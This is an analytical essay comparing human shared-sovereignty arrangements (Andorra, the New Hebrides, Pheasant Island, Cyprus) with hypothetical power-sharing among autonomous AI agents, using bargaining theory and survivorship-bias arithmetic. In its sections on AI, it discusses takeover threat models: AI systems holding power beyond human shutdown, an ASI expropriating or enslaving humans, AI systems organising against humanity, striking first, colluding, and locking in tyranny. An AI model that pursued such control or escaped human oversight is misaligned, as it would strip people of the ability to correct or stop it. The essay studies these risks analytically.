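# Limits of human shared-sovereignty precedents as guides for sharing control among AI agents

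## What shared sovereignty is and how it has been held together

Under shared sovereignty, two or more rival powers jointly hold final authority over the same territory or resource. It is uncommon, and most examples are small. France and Spain take turns governing a river island on their border. Britain and France ran a Pacific archipelago together for seventy-four years. Andorra, in the Pyrenees, has had two heads of state for most of the time since 1278, one a Catalan bishop and the other a French count, king or president.

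A similar problem may arise with advanced AI. If several AI systems came to hold real power, they would have to share or fight over control of resources, and perhaps of the long-term future. Human history is the only long record of rivals trying to share control. Its usefulness as a guide depends on what kept the human arrangements going and whether AI agents could rely on the same things.

### Joint rule, partition and power-sharing

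A condominium is a legal form of shared sovereignty in which states jointly rule a territory without dividing it into national zones. Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, traces the idea to Roman rules on undivided joint property, which medieval lawyers applied to dealings between rulers. Under Samuels's test, each state must acknowledge that the territory belongs to it jointly with the other. The earliest case recorded in any detail dates from the thirteenth century BC, when Egypt and the Hittite empire made peace and agreed to subdue rebellious subjects together, probably in Syria. From AD 688 the Byzantine emperor and the Umayyad caliph split the taxes of Cyprus equally, an arrangement that lasted some 300 years while their armies kept fighting on the mainland. Governments used condominiums most between the early nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries,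 often as a stopgap when other negotiations had failed.

The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht saw nothing in legal theory against a permanent condominium, but he doubted its practical use. States friendly enough to run a territory together, he suggested, would find a simpler solution first. Samuels is more hopeful, and blames past failures on short-term design and on an era in which governments treated sovereignty as indivisible. Lauterpacht's point does help to explain why there are so few cases. It fits medieval Cyprus badly, since those two co-rulers were at war for most of the period. (A co-ruler is any party to shared sovereignty, whether a state, a person or an AI agent.)

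The obvious alternative to a condominium is partition, in which each rival rules one zone alone. Under a condominium, each co-ruler keeps a claim on the whole territory, even if they take turns governing it. Spain governs Pheasant Island, in the river Bidasoa, from February through July and France governs it from August through January, but both remain sovereign all year. A condominium can still look a good deal like partition in daily life. In 1865 Austria and Prussia agreed to hold Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies they had won from Denmark, in joint sovereignty, but then had Prussia administer Schleswig and Austria administer Holstein.

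When groups share power inside one state, there is a single sovereign, and the groups divide its offices and vetoes among themselves. Cyprus after 1960 is an example. Its independence constitution gave the presidency to a Greek Cypriot and the vice-presidency to a Turkish Cypriot, each with a veto over foreign affairs and defence, and reserved 30 per cent of the seats in parliament for Turkish Cypriots. Neither community was sovereign, but the case is still relevant because two rival groups had to run one territory together and three outside states had promised to uphold the terms. Brčko, a district that the two constituent entities of Bosnia and Herzegovina hold in common, falls somewhere between power-sharing and shared sovereignty.

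Samuels also distinguishes a condominium from a coimperium, in which states jointly govern territory that belongs to somebody else. The standard example is the Allied occupation of Germany after 1945. Powers in a coimperium are caretakers, and caretakers tend to decide for the short term. Samuels thinks some condominia, including the Anglo-Egyptian condominium over Sudan, failed partly because the co-rulers also behaved like caretakers. A worse problem in Sudan was that Britain held all the important posts.

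### Five cases

| Case | Dates | Co-rulers | Size | Guarantor | How it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | 1278 to present | Bishop of Urgell; Count of Foix, later the French king, then the French president | 468 km² | No standing guarantor; an arbitration fixed the 1278 terms | The 1993 constitution created a parliamentary democracy and kept both co-princes as heads of state |
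| Pheasant Island | 1659 to present | France; Spain | 0.007 km², uninhabited | None | Continues, with a six-month rotation under an agreement of 1901 |
| New Hebrides | 1906–1980 | Britain; France | About 12,200 km² | None | Independence as Vanuatu |
| Canton and Enderbury Islands | 1939–1979 | Britain; United States | Two atolls in a group of eight islands totalling about 41 km² | None | Both powers gave up control when Kiribati became independent, ten years before the agreed term ran out |
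| Cyprus after 1960 | 1960–1963 | Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot communities | 9,251 km² | Britain, Greece and Turkey | Joint government collapsed amid fighting in December 1963; Turkey invaded in 1974 and the island remains divided |

By Samuels's test, only Pheasant Island and the New Hebrides are clear condominia. Andorra's co-rulers are a head of state and a bishop whose rights have never passed to Spain, so Samuels declines to count it as a condominium "per se", although another footnote in the same article treats it as one. The two governments that shared control of Canton and Enderbury never admitted joint ownership. In their notes of April 1939, which the American Journal of International Law reprinted in *Agreement over Canton and Enderbury Islands*, they accepted joint control "without prejudice to their respective claims". Each set aside its claim to the whole, leaving ownership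 unresolved. Pheasant Island's joint status is usually dated to the 1659 Treaty of the Pyrenees, but on one legal reading the condominium began only in 1856, when a treaty merged the separate parts held by France and Spain.

The past cases one would use to estimate how a new case will go (the reference class) are therefore varied. There is also the question of why people remember these cases and not others.

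The New Hebrides gives the fullest picture of joint rule in practice. Britain and France each kept authority over their own nationals, and they governed the indigenous population together. A British and a French resident commissioner had to agree on every major decision. The territory had two police forces, each under its own commandant, and a Joint Court with a British judge, a French judge and a neutral third member nominated by the King of Spain. Each power paid for its own administration, while a common fund of local revenue and equal contributions paid for shared services such as public works. In their 1907 instructions, the two governments said that one motive for combining their rights was to "provide against the possible appearance of a third Power".

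The New Hebrides condominium was clumsy, and locals nicknamed it the Pandemonium. Samuels still rates it highly because it lasted a long time and because both powers kept an active presence, which preserved the balance between them. The arrangement suited its co-rulers for decades but served the islanders poorly, since they were officially stateless and needed a document signed by both commissioners to travel abroad.

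Canton and Enderbury needed a far simpler administration. The United States wanted landing strips, and Britain was mainly interested in phosphate. Papers Past's *Canton Island*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 1939, put the population of the eight-island group at sixty. The agreement provided for one American and one British official, and allowed an American company to build an airport if British aircraft could also use it for a fee. Joint control would last fifty years and then continue until both sides agreed to change or end it.

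### Why rivals would share at all

The usual explanation starts from the losses that fighting causes. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever go to war when war destroys things that both sides value. Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, with x going to A and 1 − x to B. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and A and B suffer losses of cA and cB. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A therefore prefers a peaceful split whenever x is above p − cA, and B prefers one whenever x is below p + cB. Every division between those limits is better for both sides than war, and together these divisions form the bargaining range.

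If p = 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. This range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two losses, because the sides can share the value that war would have destroyed.

Fearon measures the losses from a war relative to the value of what is being fought over. Even a war that would do little damage counts as a large loss if neither side much wants the territory. Pheasant Island is two-thirds of a hectare of mud and trees, and the losses from a war over it would be so many times its value that almost any division is better than fighting.

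The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Neither side can prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a sure half. The prize must also divide finely enough for some feasible split to fall inside the range.

The assumption that the disputed thing can be divided looks like the doubtful one for sovereignty, since a throne or a holy city cannot be split into parts. Fearon replies that rivals can pay each other, link one dispute to another, draw lots or alternate. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian war, the candidates could in principle have taken turns as king. Nobody seems to have proposed this, and Fearon concedes that it would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. France and Spain do alternate sovereignty over Pheasant Island, which has no inhabitants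 and where no convention prevents it. Domestic politics is therefore often the obstacle to division, and co-rulers without a domestic public might find division easier than states do.

Bargaining can still fail when each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose A privately puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. If war costs each side 0.1, A will insist on at least 0.7 and B on at least 0.5, so no split can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Fearon considers private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it one of the two convincing explanations for war between rational states.

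### Why a good split may fail

The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would be better for everyone fails because a party cannot be trusted to keep it later. In the example, suppose A and B settle on 0.6 for A, which both prefer to war today. The agreement still has to hold in later years, and no court can enforce it. If B expects that A will at some point be able to take the rest easily, B has little reason to rely on A's promise to stop at 0.6, and may reject a split that it would have accepted from a partner who could be bound. This can happen even if A is sincere when it signs, because B is worried about what A will want later.

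Shared sovereignty over Schleswig-Holstein broke down quickly. Austria and Prussia each ran one duchy alone, so neither could easily monitor the other. Samuels concludes that such a design can succeed only between states that trust one another. Within a year of the convention, the two states had fought a war, and under the peace treaty Austria transferred all its rights in both duchies to Prussia.

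Powell (2006) gives the commitment problem an even larger role than Fearon does. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize might leave no possible bargain, but Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even then, and that the difficulty is getting the parties to honour a bargain. Powell attributes this difficulty to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* gives examples in which distrust seems to have ruled out a deal altogether. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, largely because they did not believe that any agreement with Hitler would be enforceable. Similar doubts about Saddam Hussein's promises on nuclear weapons worked against a settlement before the second Gulf war. Yet many long conflicts do end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that they last so long because neither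 side can trust the other. In those cases, either the distrust fades or something else takes the place of trust.

Shared sovereignty may hold without trust if the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it without outside enforcement because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Whether a given split is self-enforcing depends mostly on the circumstances. Terms that would be safe between two equal and slow-moving empires could be worthless when one power is about to overtake the other.

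### The supports

A support is a condition outside the text of an agreement that helps the agreement last. Four supports matter for the comparison with AI because human co-rulers have often had them and AI agents might not.

A guarantor is an outside party strong enough to punish any co-ruler that breaks the agreement. Signing a treaty of guarantee is not enough to make a party a guarantor in this sense. The UN Security Council guaranteed the integrity of the Free Territory of Trieste after the Second World War, but according to Samuels, Yugoslavia absorbed its zone as soon as the treaty took effect. Cyprus had three guarantors on paper, and one of them invaded the island.

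Shared sovereignty is also easier to sustain when the stakes are bounded and grow slowly. An atoll with a landing strip, for example, will not be worth a thousand times more in ten years. Samuels would say that joint rule can work even when more is at stake, and points to the Gulf of Fonseca, where El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua share waters with valuable fish and minerals. Low stakes do not guarantee calm, either. Prussia and its neighbour created the Moresnet condominium in 1816 because both wanted a zinc mine, but Prussia pressed its claim more aggressively around 1900, after the zinc had run out.

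Turnover among human leaders also helps hold shared sovereignty together. An ambitious ruler eventually dies or loses office, and the successor may not care about the same quarrel. The French share of Andorra passed from the counts of Foix to the king in 1589 and to the state after the Revolution. But a successor can just as easily abandon a predecessor's promises.

Finally, past co-rulers could do little to shift power suddenly. Armies and economies took years to build, and neighbours could see them growing, so a co-ruler seldom had to fear that its partner would gain a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to take control whatever the others do) before it could respond.

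In contrast to these four, the ability to check promises may be a stronger support among AI agents than it ever was among people. A British commissioner in the New Hebrides could read his French colleague's letters and count his policemen, but he could not examine the man's intentions. An AI agent's intentions depend on software, which another party might in principle inspect. If such inspection worked, it would directly address the commitment problem, because B could check how A would act instead of guessing.

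### What AI agents sharing control would mean

An autonomous AI agent here means an AI system that pursues goals and holds power in its own right, not on a human's instructions. An AI-empowered government is a human government whose military, economic or administrative power rests largely on AI systems. Two autonomous AI agents sharing a territory would be a new kind of case, whereas two AI-empowered governments sharing one would be a variant of the old problem of human governments sharing sovereignty, with more powerful tools.

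AI agents would be more likely to share the things that make an AI system powerful, such as data centres, the electricity that runs them, factories, money and weapons, than to share land. They might also share the authority to decide how anyone uses resources that nobody has reached yet. Some of this is easy to divide. Two agents could split computing capacity 60 to 40 more exactly than two kings could split a province, but if each then ruled its portion alone, that would be partition. Shared sovereignty would need an arrangement closer to the one in the New Hebrides, with a common fund, a procedure for settling disputes, and a rule that neither agent could take certain actions, such as using a weapon or building a more capable successor, without the other's consent. With more than two agents, a majority could decide. The United States, Britain and Germany tried this in Samoa from 1889, using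 a three-member tribunal that ruled by simple majority. The arrangement lasted ten years, and Samuels warns that majority voting can turn divisive when one party keeps casting the deciding vote.

Co-rulers must share final authority. The resident commissioners in the New Hebrides made joint decisions every working day, but they were not co-rulers, because London and Paris could overrule or recall them. AI systems that allocate a shared budget while people can still switch them off are in the same position as the commissioners. They become co-rulers only when no human can reverse what they agree. The people affected would then be in roughly the same position as the islanders, who lived under two authorities and were citizens of neither.

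## Four views on whether history can guide power-sharing among AI agents

Few writers discuss condominiums and AI together. Lawyers who study joint rule write about states, and people who study conflict involving AI systems mostly draw on theories of war. Applying the history of the New Hebrides to two AI agents that share control of a power grid therefore requires combining these literatures and filling the gaps with inference.

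People could take four views on whether history can guide power-sharing among AI agents. They might think that the lessons of past cooperation carry over, or that AI agents would lack the supports that made past cooperation possible. They might also think that AI agents could do better than any human precedent, or that a lasting division of power would be dangerous even if it worked. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone could believe that AI agents will be better than humans at keeping agreements and fear the lasting division of power that could result.

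### The lessons carry over

The argument for relying on the human record goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether rivals cooperate without an outside enforcer depends on what each gains by keeping the terms and loses by breaking them. It does not matter whether the rivals are human.
2. People have often cooperated without a state, and rival states can share territory for a long time if they design the arrangement to last.
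3. AI agents will respond to incentives and will care about the distant future.

Conclusion: the human record is a usable guide to whether AI agents could share control, and on what terms.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues in detail for the claims about incentives. Thompson imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than the best humans, that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. If humans can punish theft, and doing so would harm them less than ignoring it, the ASI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

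Suppose the ASI is too strong for anyone to punish, but humans can move some of their production to the territory of a rival ASI. If the ASI steals everything, it gets S now and only s in each later period, because people have left. If it takes a moderate amount, it gets T in every period, where T is less than S but more than s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the ASI gives to the next period relative to this one. Moderation is then worth T/(1 − δ), while theft is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The ASI holds back if

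δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, for example, it holds back if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a real ASI's δ to be well above such a threshold, because a system that can restore itself from backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

The same inequality applies when humans have nowhere to go, since people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. In Thompson's bleakest case, an ASI has only one opportunity to take from humans. Humans can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, until the ASI pays them in advance. Thompson adapts this from a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The worst outcome therefore requires that humans can neither punish the ASI nor leave, and that the ASI cares little about the future.

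Thompson also draws on economic research about people who had no state to enforce their agreements, including medieval Maghribi traders, diamond dealers and the mafia. He writes that this research shows "cooperation is robust to statelessness in a huge variety of contexts". It is good evidence that rivals can cooperate without a guarantor, but weaker evidence about shared sovereignty, because two diamond dealers who fall out can each find other people to trade with.

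Thompson is writing about an ASI and the humans beneath it, so applying the model to two AI co-rulers is an inference, though the algebra transfers easily. Let T be what a co-ruler gets each year by keeping the agreement, S what it gets by seizing everything this year, and s what it gets in each later year once its partner retaliates. The inequality then gives the condition for a self-enforcing agreement. But s is low only if the partner can still retaliate. If a successful grab brings a decisive advantage, s may be higher than T, and then the co-ruler will break the agreement however patient it is.

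Thompson also does not explain how the ASIs keep the peace among themselves. When they compete for human output, he assumes a stable partition in which each ASI has its own area and cannot take anything from its rivals. He lists collusion between ASIs as one way humans could lose their chance to leave. If AI agents shared sovereignty successfully, the people under them might face a single joint ruler with no competitor to flee to. On Thompson's logic, a patient joint ruler would tax them instead of plundering them, but they would still be worse off than under rivals who had to compete for them.

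Some safety researchers want AI systems to have only short-term preferences, hoping this will make them less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful agent that ignores the future has no reason to leave anything for later. By the same reasoning, short-sighted agents would make bad partners in shared sovereignty.

Samuels gives reasons to learn from condominiums in particular. When a war or an arbitrator gives disputed land to one side, the loser keeps its claim and waits for a chance to take the land back. Ethiopia and Eritrea sent their border dispute to binding arbitration, and in 2002 the panel drew a line that fully satisfied neither. Ethiopia was still rejecting it when Samuels wrote in 2008. Sharing the land in a condominium avoids creating such a loser. Samuels also thinks that states have become more willing to give up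 part of their sovereignty, and cites the European Union as evidence.

The practical advice is that co-rulers should plan for the long term and apply laws and taxes jointly. They should agree at the start on who makes the final decision when they disagree, perhaps a jointly chosen governor or an independent court. They also need rules on matters such as citizenship, voting, public services, defence and movement. An AI agent could follow most of this advice as easily as a state could.

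Some other lessons depend on geography. Samuels distinguishes colonial condominia, which lie far from the states that run them, from frontier condominia, which border those states. Frontier condominia are harder to run because of practical problems like border crossings and the flow of currency, and Samuels says they have generally not lasted as long. His own cases fit this pattern poorly. Moresnet, on a frontier, lasted 103 years, almost thirty years longer than the colonial New Hebrides, and Andorra, also on a frontier, has outlasted both. His claim that shared waters are easier to manage than shared land is more convincing, since states usually want only access to the resources in the water.

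Two AI agents sharing spare computing capacity might be like two states sharing a fishing ground. Agents that shared the data centres they ran on would be in a worse position than any frontier power, because they would have no home territory to fall back on. France, for example, could have lost the New Hebrides without endangering Paris.

The legal scholar James Schneider, whom Samuels quotes, held that each condominium is too unusual for anyone to derive general rules from it. If he was right, the record cannot guide the next human condominium, let alone one between AI agents. Samuels replies that Schneider relied partly on arrangements made after the First World War that were not really condominiums. This removes some of Schneider's evidence, but the remaining cases are still few and very different. Samuels is more optimistic, but governments have shown little eagerness to test his view.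 The recent proposals he lists include Gibraltar, the Caspian Sea, and the West Bank and Gaza, but he thinks only the one for Brčko received serious attention.

### The supports are missing

Others accept that human rivals have sometimes shared power but doubt that this tells us much about AI agents. Their argument could go like this:

1. Where shared sovereignty has lasted, it has usually had help from supports such as low stakes, turnover among rulers and slow shifts in power.
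2. Advanced AI agents would lack most of these supports.
3. Without them, rivals are much more likely to misjudge each other's strength and to distrust each other's promises.

Conclusion: the survival of Andorra or Pheasant Island gives little reason to expect AI agents to share control peacefully.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein gives the fullest defence of something like the third premise. He writes about war between humans and AI systems, not conflict among AI agents. The systems he considers have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because bargaining theory explains little about a conflict as unequal as one between a person and an ant-hill.

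Goldstein uses the bargaining model that Fearon developed, with one small change. He supposes that war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so a side with probability p of winning expects p(1 − d) from fighting. His set-up implies a limit on how far the two sides can disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at pA, and B puts A's chance at pB. A peaceful split that satisfies both exists only if

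pA − pB ≤ d/(1 − d).

The two estimates can differ by 25 percentage points before bargaining fails if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but by only about 5 points if it would destroy a twentieth. Goldstein expects a conflict with AI to be fought largely through digital means, over information and control of the internet. Such a war might destroy less than a conventional one, in which case smaller differences between the estimates could make bargaining fail. This is an inference, and a cyberattack on a power grid could do enormous damage.

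Goldstein also expects the errors to be large. Test scores for AI systems do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. AI systems often behave unpredictably in new situations, and their own developers know little about how they will pursue their goals. He doubts that humans and AI systems would agree about the odds, although two sides can in principle agree even when both find the outcome hard to predict. AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from humans, and many people may be too dismissive of AI to bargain with it at all.

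Goldstein also worries about the commitment problem more broadly, which he traces partly to shifts in power. Humans who expect AI systems to be much stronger in the next round of bargaining may prefer to fight while their odds are good. The AI systems can anticipate this and may strike first. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. He considers sudden jumps the most dangerous because rational parties can often adjust a bargain to keep up with gradual change.

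Some compromises would shift power. AI systems would be a little stronger in the next negotiation if humans let them improve themselves a little, and weaker if they accepted an off-switch. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. Two AI agents would face the same difficulty in deciding whether either may build a more capable successor.

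Goldstein's other commitment problem concerns how wars stay limited. He draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how people coordinate without communicating by settling on an obvious option, or focal point. A shoreline is an obvious place for an army to stop, and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons is an obvious limit on how it fights. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back therefore makes sense for a side only if it thinks its enemy is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Shared conventions give each side that confidence, and Goldstein thinks that humans and AI systems would have few of them. Humans protect enemy civilians partly so that the enemy will protect theirs, but an AI system may have no civilians,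 cities or territory to protect.

Several of Goldstein's reasons concern differences between humans and machines, so they may not apply to AI agents dealing with each other. Two AI agents might think at similar speeds, analyse evidence in similar ways and depend on similar data centres. They could then threaten and spare the same kinds of things, a symmetry that Goldstein finds missing between AI systems and people. He recommends building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together. If similar designs do make cooperation easier, AI agents with a common origin would start with an advantage that many human rivals lacked.

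The argument from power shifts applies much better to AI co-rulers. It may even be stronger for them, because either one might suddenly become much more powerful, whereas Goldstein mostly worries about one growing side. The lack of a track record would also be a problem. His paper therefore backs the claim about missing supports mainly as it concerns the speed of change.

Another part of the paper gives reason for optimism about relations between AI systems. To explain how these systems could fight humanity, Goldstein describes how they might form a government. They could vote online, pool money, use cyberattacks to punish members that broke the rules, and eventually set up police forces and levy taxes. Agents that could do this would already have solved much of the problem of enforcing agreements among themselves.

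### AI agents can do better than any precedent

A more hopeful view starts from the same theory of war:

1. Rational rivals fight mainly because they cannot trust each other's promises or verify each other's claims.
2. AI systems could enforce promises and verify claims well enough for rivals to reach a deal.
3. Once they can do so, every party will prefer a guaranteed share to an expensive gamble on winning everything.

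Conclusion: advanced AI could bring rivalry to an end by agreement, and the human record underestimates what is possible.

Within a country, people who barely know each other can sign contracts because the state will punish whoever breaks them. No institution has ever had the power to do this for the whole world, and rival states would not have trusted one with it. Rivals might be able to build an AI system together to act as this enforcer. If they gave it control of their weapons and a set of rules to follow, it might keep to those rules indefinitely, which no human institution can promise.

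Agents with conflicting goals can still reach a deal. If A and B in the earlier example both refuse to divide the prize, they can hold a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of getting everything, the same chance it would have in a war. Without the war's destruction, A expects 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B expects 0.4 instead of 0.3. This fails if one agent values the other's losses for their own sake, because the destruction that makes war unattractive to most parties would then be part of war's appeal to that agent.

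The premise about verification is harder to defend. AI agents could inspect each other's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a system behaves), keep those weights in joint custody, or train a common successor. None of these methods is foolproof. Knowing an agent's weights does not by itself tell you what the agent will do, and one party could secretly sabotage a jointly trained successor. People who hold the hopeful view reply that the parties need only enough confidence to make a deal better than the alternative, and that humans have kept many treaties without being able to inspect each other's minds.

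The parties also would not have to settle everything in one negotiation. They might start with a small agreement and extend it in steps, perhaps very quickly by human standards. The original form of the argument is about human leaders who let AI systems negotiate for them, so it also requires those leaders to trust the systems. Autonomous AI agents would not need anyone's permission, so they could presumably reach agreements sooner, though people would then have less influence over the terms.

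Critics say that higher stakes could just as easily lead to war. A party that might lose everything may attack before any agreement is ready because it cannot tolerate the uncertainty. To answer them, optimists would have to show that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the danger of one party taking control. So far they have replied that higher stakes also give everyone more reason to negotiate, and that when one party approaches a decisive advantage, the others will want to bargain or make threats while they still can. That may be true, but it does not show whether they would finish bargaining in time.

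Two works about rivalry between states support the critics. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make a race extremely dangerous, partly because it would raise the risk of a great-power war. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their survival first. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* adds that people will probably recognise only in hindsight the moment when AI becomes decisive. If a state fears permanent subordination and does not know how close that moment is, it has a reason to act early, possibly with nuclear weapons.

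*Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight that the participants can verify. If the participating states jointly held final authority over the programme, they would share sovereignty over an AI system. The proposal comes closer to a condominium than most ideas in this area, although it would have governments sharing control of the AI.

The hopeful argument gives good reasons to think rivals would want a settlement once reliable enforcement existed, but it is much less convincing about the period before then. Its supporters accept that negotiation, verification and trust could develop slowly, and that one party could gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

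### A lasting division would itself be a danger

Suppose the optimists are right and AI systems can enforce an agreement for as long as the parties like. Some people find this prospect more worrying than the failure of the agreement:

1. A division of power enforced by AI would reflect who was strong when the parties made it.
2. Some of those parties might be tyrants, or AI agents loyal to tyrants.
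3. Reliable enforcement could remove the usual ways in which tyrannies end, such as the ruler's death, a revolt or pressure from abroad.

A division of power that lasted forever could be much worse than one that broke down, so people should not judge a precedent by how long it survived.

People raise this worry most often about plans for the United States and China to develop advanced AI together. Each country might receive a share of future resources, including parts of space, to use however it liked. Over a very long period, one dictator's share could contain far more people than have ever lived. If the agreement prevented anyone from interfering, those people would have no prospect of outside help. This would be lock-in, a situation that becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time.

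The optimists largely concede the point. They expect a settlement to serve whoever holds power when the parties reach it, and they recognise that leaders with loyal AI systems could permanently take everything from their own citizens. But people who fear a lasting division have not found a clearly safer alternative. Refusing to deal with a dictator could lead to a war in which many more people die, and a dictator might also leave most people in the territory with decent lives.

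The tyrant might also be an AI agent, and Thompson's analysis then offers limited comfort. He argues that even an ASI that enslaved people would have reason to keep them fed, healthy and educated if this increased what they produced. That reason lasts only while the ruler wants their output, so it would not restrain a ruler who had an ideology to impose or whose machines could do all the work more cheaply. Freedom to move from one ruler's share to another would protect people better and make a permanent division much less frightening, although the rulers might well agree to forbid such moves.

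Partition and shared sovereignty also have different effects when one ruler is a tyrant. Giving a tyrant a permanent share is a kind of partition, since nobody else has any authority inside it. Under a condominium, a decent co-ruler would have a say over the whole territory and could veto the worst abuses, but the tyrant could also veto improvements everywhere. History gives only weak grounds for expecting a second ruler to help much. Britain and France both had parliaments at home, yet their joint rule left the New Hebrideans stateless for decades.

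No human precedent tests this fear directly, because all of the arrangements could be changed. The New Hebrides became independent, and Andorra adopted a parliamentary constitution after seven centuries. Both changes improved the position of the people who lived there. An enforcer that held the co-rulers to their original terms might have prevented these changes.

### Where the views part

People on all four sides can accept the same theory of bargaining, but they disagree about the facts to which they apply it and about whether a lasting agreement is a good thing. One especially important fact is whether a co-ruler can retaliate after its partner cheats. Thompson's reasoning can apply to AI co-rulers only if they keep that ability, and Goldstein's account of sudden power shifts suggests they might lose it. The hopeful view depends heavily on reliable enforcement because it would make retaliation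 less necessary.

| Premise | The lessons carry over | The supports are missing | AI agents can do better | A lasting division is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals need the old supports in order to share power | No, if they are patient and the terms are good | Yes, or something equally strong | No, AI enforcement could replace them | Some of them, such as mortality, also limited tyranny |
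| Power will shift slowly enough for agreements to keep up | Yes, or a cheated partner can at least retaliate | Probably not | Uncertain, but rapid change also adds pressure to settle | Not central |
| AI agents can check each other's promises | Helpful but not essential | Doubtful | Yes, well enough | Yes, and this could make a bad agreement permanent |
| AI agents resemble past co-rulers in the ways that matter | Yes, because they respond to incentives | No, because their circumstances differ too much | No, because they have better tools | No, because their agreements might never end |
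| An agreement that lasts is a success | Generally yes | Yes, but it is unlikely | Usually, depending on who holds power when it begins | Not unless the people living under it are protected |

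## What the surviving cases can and cannot show

Forecasting from past cases requires knowing how many there were and how they came to be remembered, and both are uncertain for shared sovereignty.

### How many condominiums there have been

By a generous count, there are 15 existing condominiums and 38 former ones, with eight places inside the Holy Roman Empire counted separately. Andorra is in neither group because it is itself a state.

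Eleven of the 15 current condominiums have no inhabitants. Eight of these are lakes, rivers or areas of sea, and the other three are a dam, Pheasant Island and a ten-metre-wide road on the Kyrgyz–Tajik border. People live in Abyei (shared by Sudan and South Sudan), Brčko, Koalou (administered jointly by Benin and Burkina Faso) and research stations in Antarctica. Most current condominiums are also fairly young. Among those with a known starting date, only Pheasant Island and the shared stretch of the Moselle (1816) are older than the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

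For 26 of the former condominiums there are at least rough start and end dates.

| Duration | Number | Former condominiums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | 11 | Schleswig-Holstein, French Guiana, Togoland, wartime Croatia, Walvis Bay, Germany after 1945 (except Berlin), Egypt under Anglo-French control, the Spanish Netherlands, Spitsbergen, Bosnia, Samoa |
| 28 to 74 years | 9 | Oregon, Kraków, Tangier, Canton and Enderbury, Nauru, the Saudi–Kuwaiti neutral zone, Sudan, Courland, New Hebrides |
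| More than 100 years | 6 | Moresnet (103), the Norwegian–Russian common district (142), medieval Cyprus (about 300), Friesland (328), Erfurt (over 400), Maastricht (about 500) |

The median duration is a little over 31 years, but an arrangement that ended did not necessarily fail. Nauru and the New Hebrides became independent, and Lübeck sold its share of Bergedorf to Hamburg in 1868. Revolutionary France annexed the village of Nennig, regardless of how well its co-rulers got along. In Schleswig-Holstein, the co-rulers went to war with each other. That ending should be the most worrying one for sharing control among AI agents, but a table of durations does not distinguish it from the others.

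The count also leaves a lot out. The Holy Roman Empire contained many more condominiums than the eight with their own entries, and most of the other cases involve European states or their colonies. Proposals that were never carried out are missing too. Gibraltar's voters rejected joint British and Spanish sovereignty in 2002, and Canada and Denmark came close to sharing Hans Island in 2012 but divided it ten years later.

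Other entries arguably do not belong on the list. The occupation of Germany was a coimperium (joint rule without joint sovereignty), and only seven of the 29 states that govern Antarctica claim any of it. A strict list would be much shorter, and any success rate would be based on only a few cases.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Survivorship bias arises when cases that lasted are more likely to be remembered than cases that failed. Suppose rivals made 100 arrangements to share territory, of which 20 lasted and 80 failed. If historians recorded 18 of the 20 that lasted but only 24 of the 80 that failed, a reader would find 42 cases and conclude that 43 per cent of such arrangements last, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

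The size of the error depends on how much better historians record successes than failures:

apparent odds of lasting = true odds × (share of lasting cases recorded ÷ share of failed cases recorded).

In the example, the true odds that an arrangement lasts are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Historians are three times as likely to record a lasting case as a failed one, so the apparent odds are 0.75, which is a success rate of 43 per cent. If they were ten times as likely, the apparent success rate would be 71 per cent. The error can also go the other way, since a short arrangement that ends in a famous war may be easier to remember than an uneventful one that works.

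Nobody knows the real ratio, but the dates of the former condominiums suggest that it has changed over time. All five dated cases that began before 1700 lasted more than a century, but only one of the 21 later cases, Moresnet, did. A two-year arrangement from 1250 could easily have disappeared from the record, whereas Britain and France's two years of joint rule in Togoland are well documented. The very long early cases are therefore weaker evidence of durability than they look, although medieval rulers may also have been better at sharing, as the Holy Roman Empire had a court that heard disputes between co-rulers.

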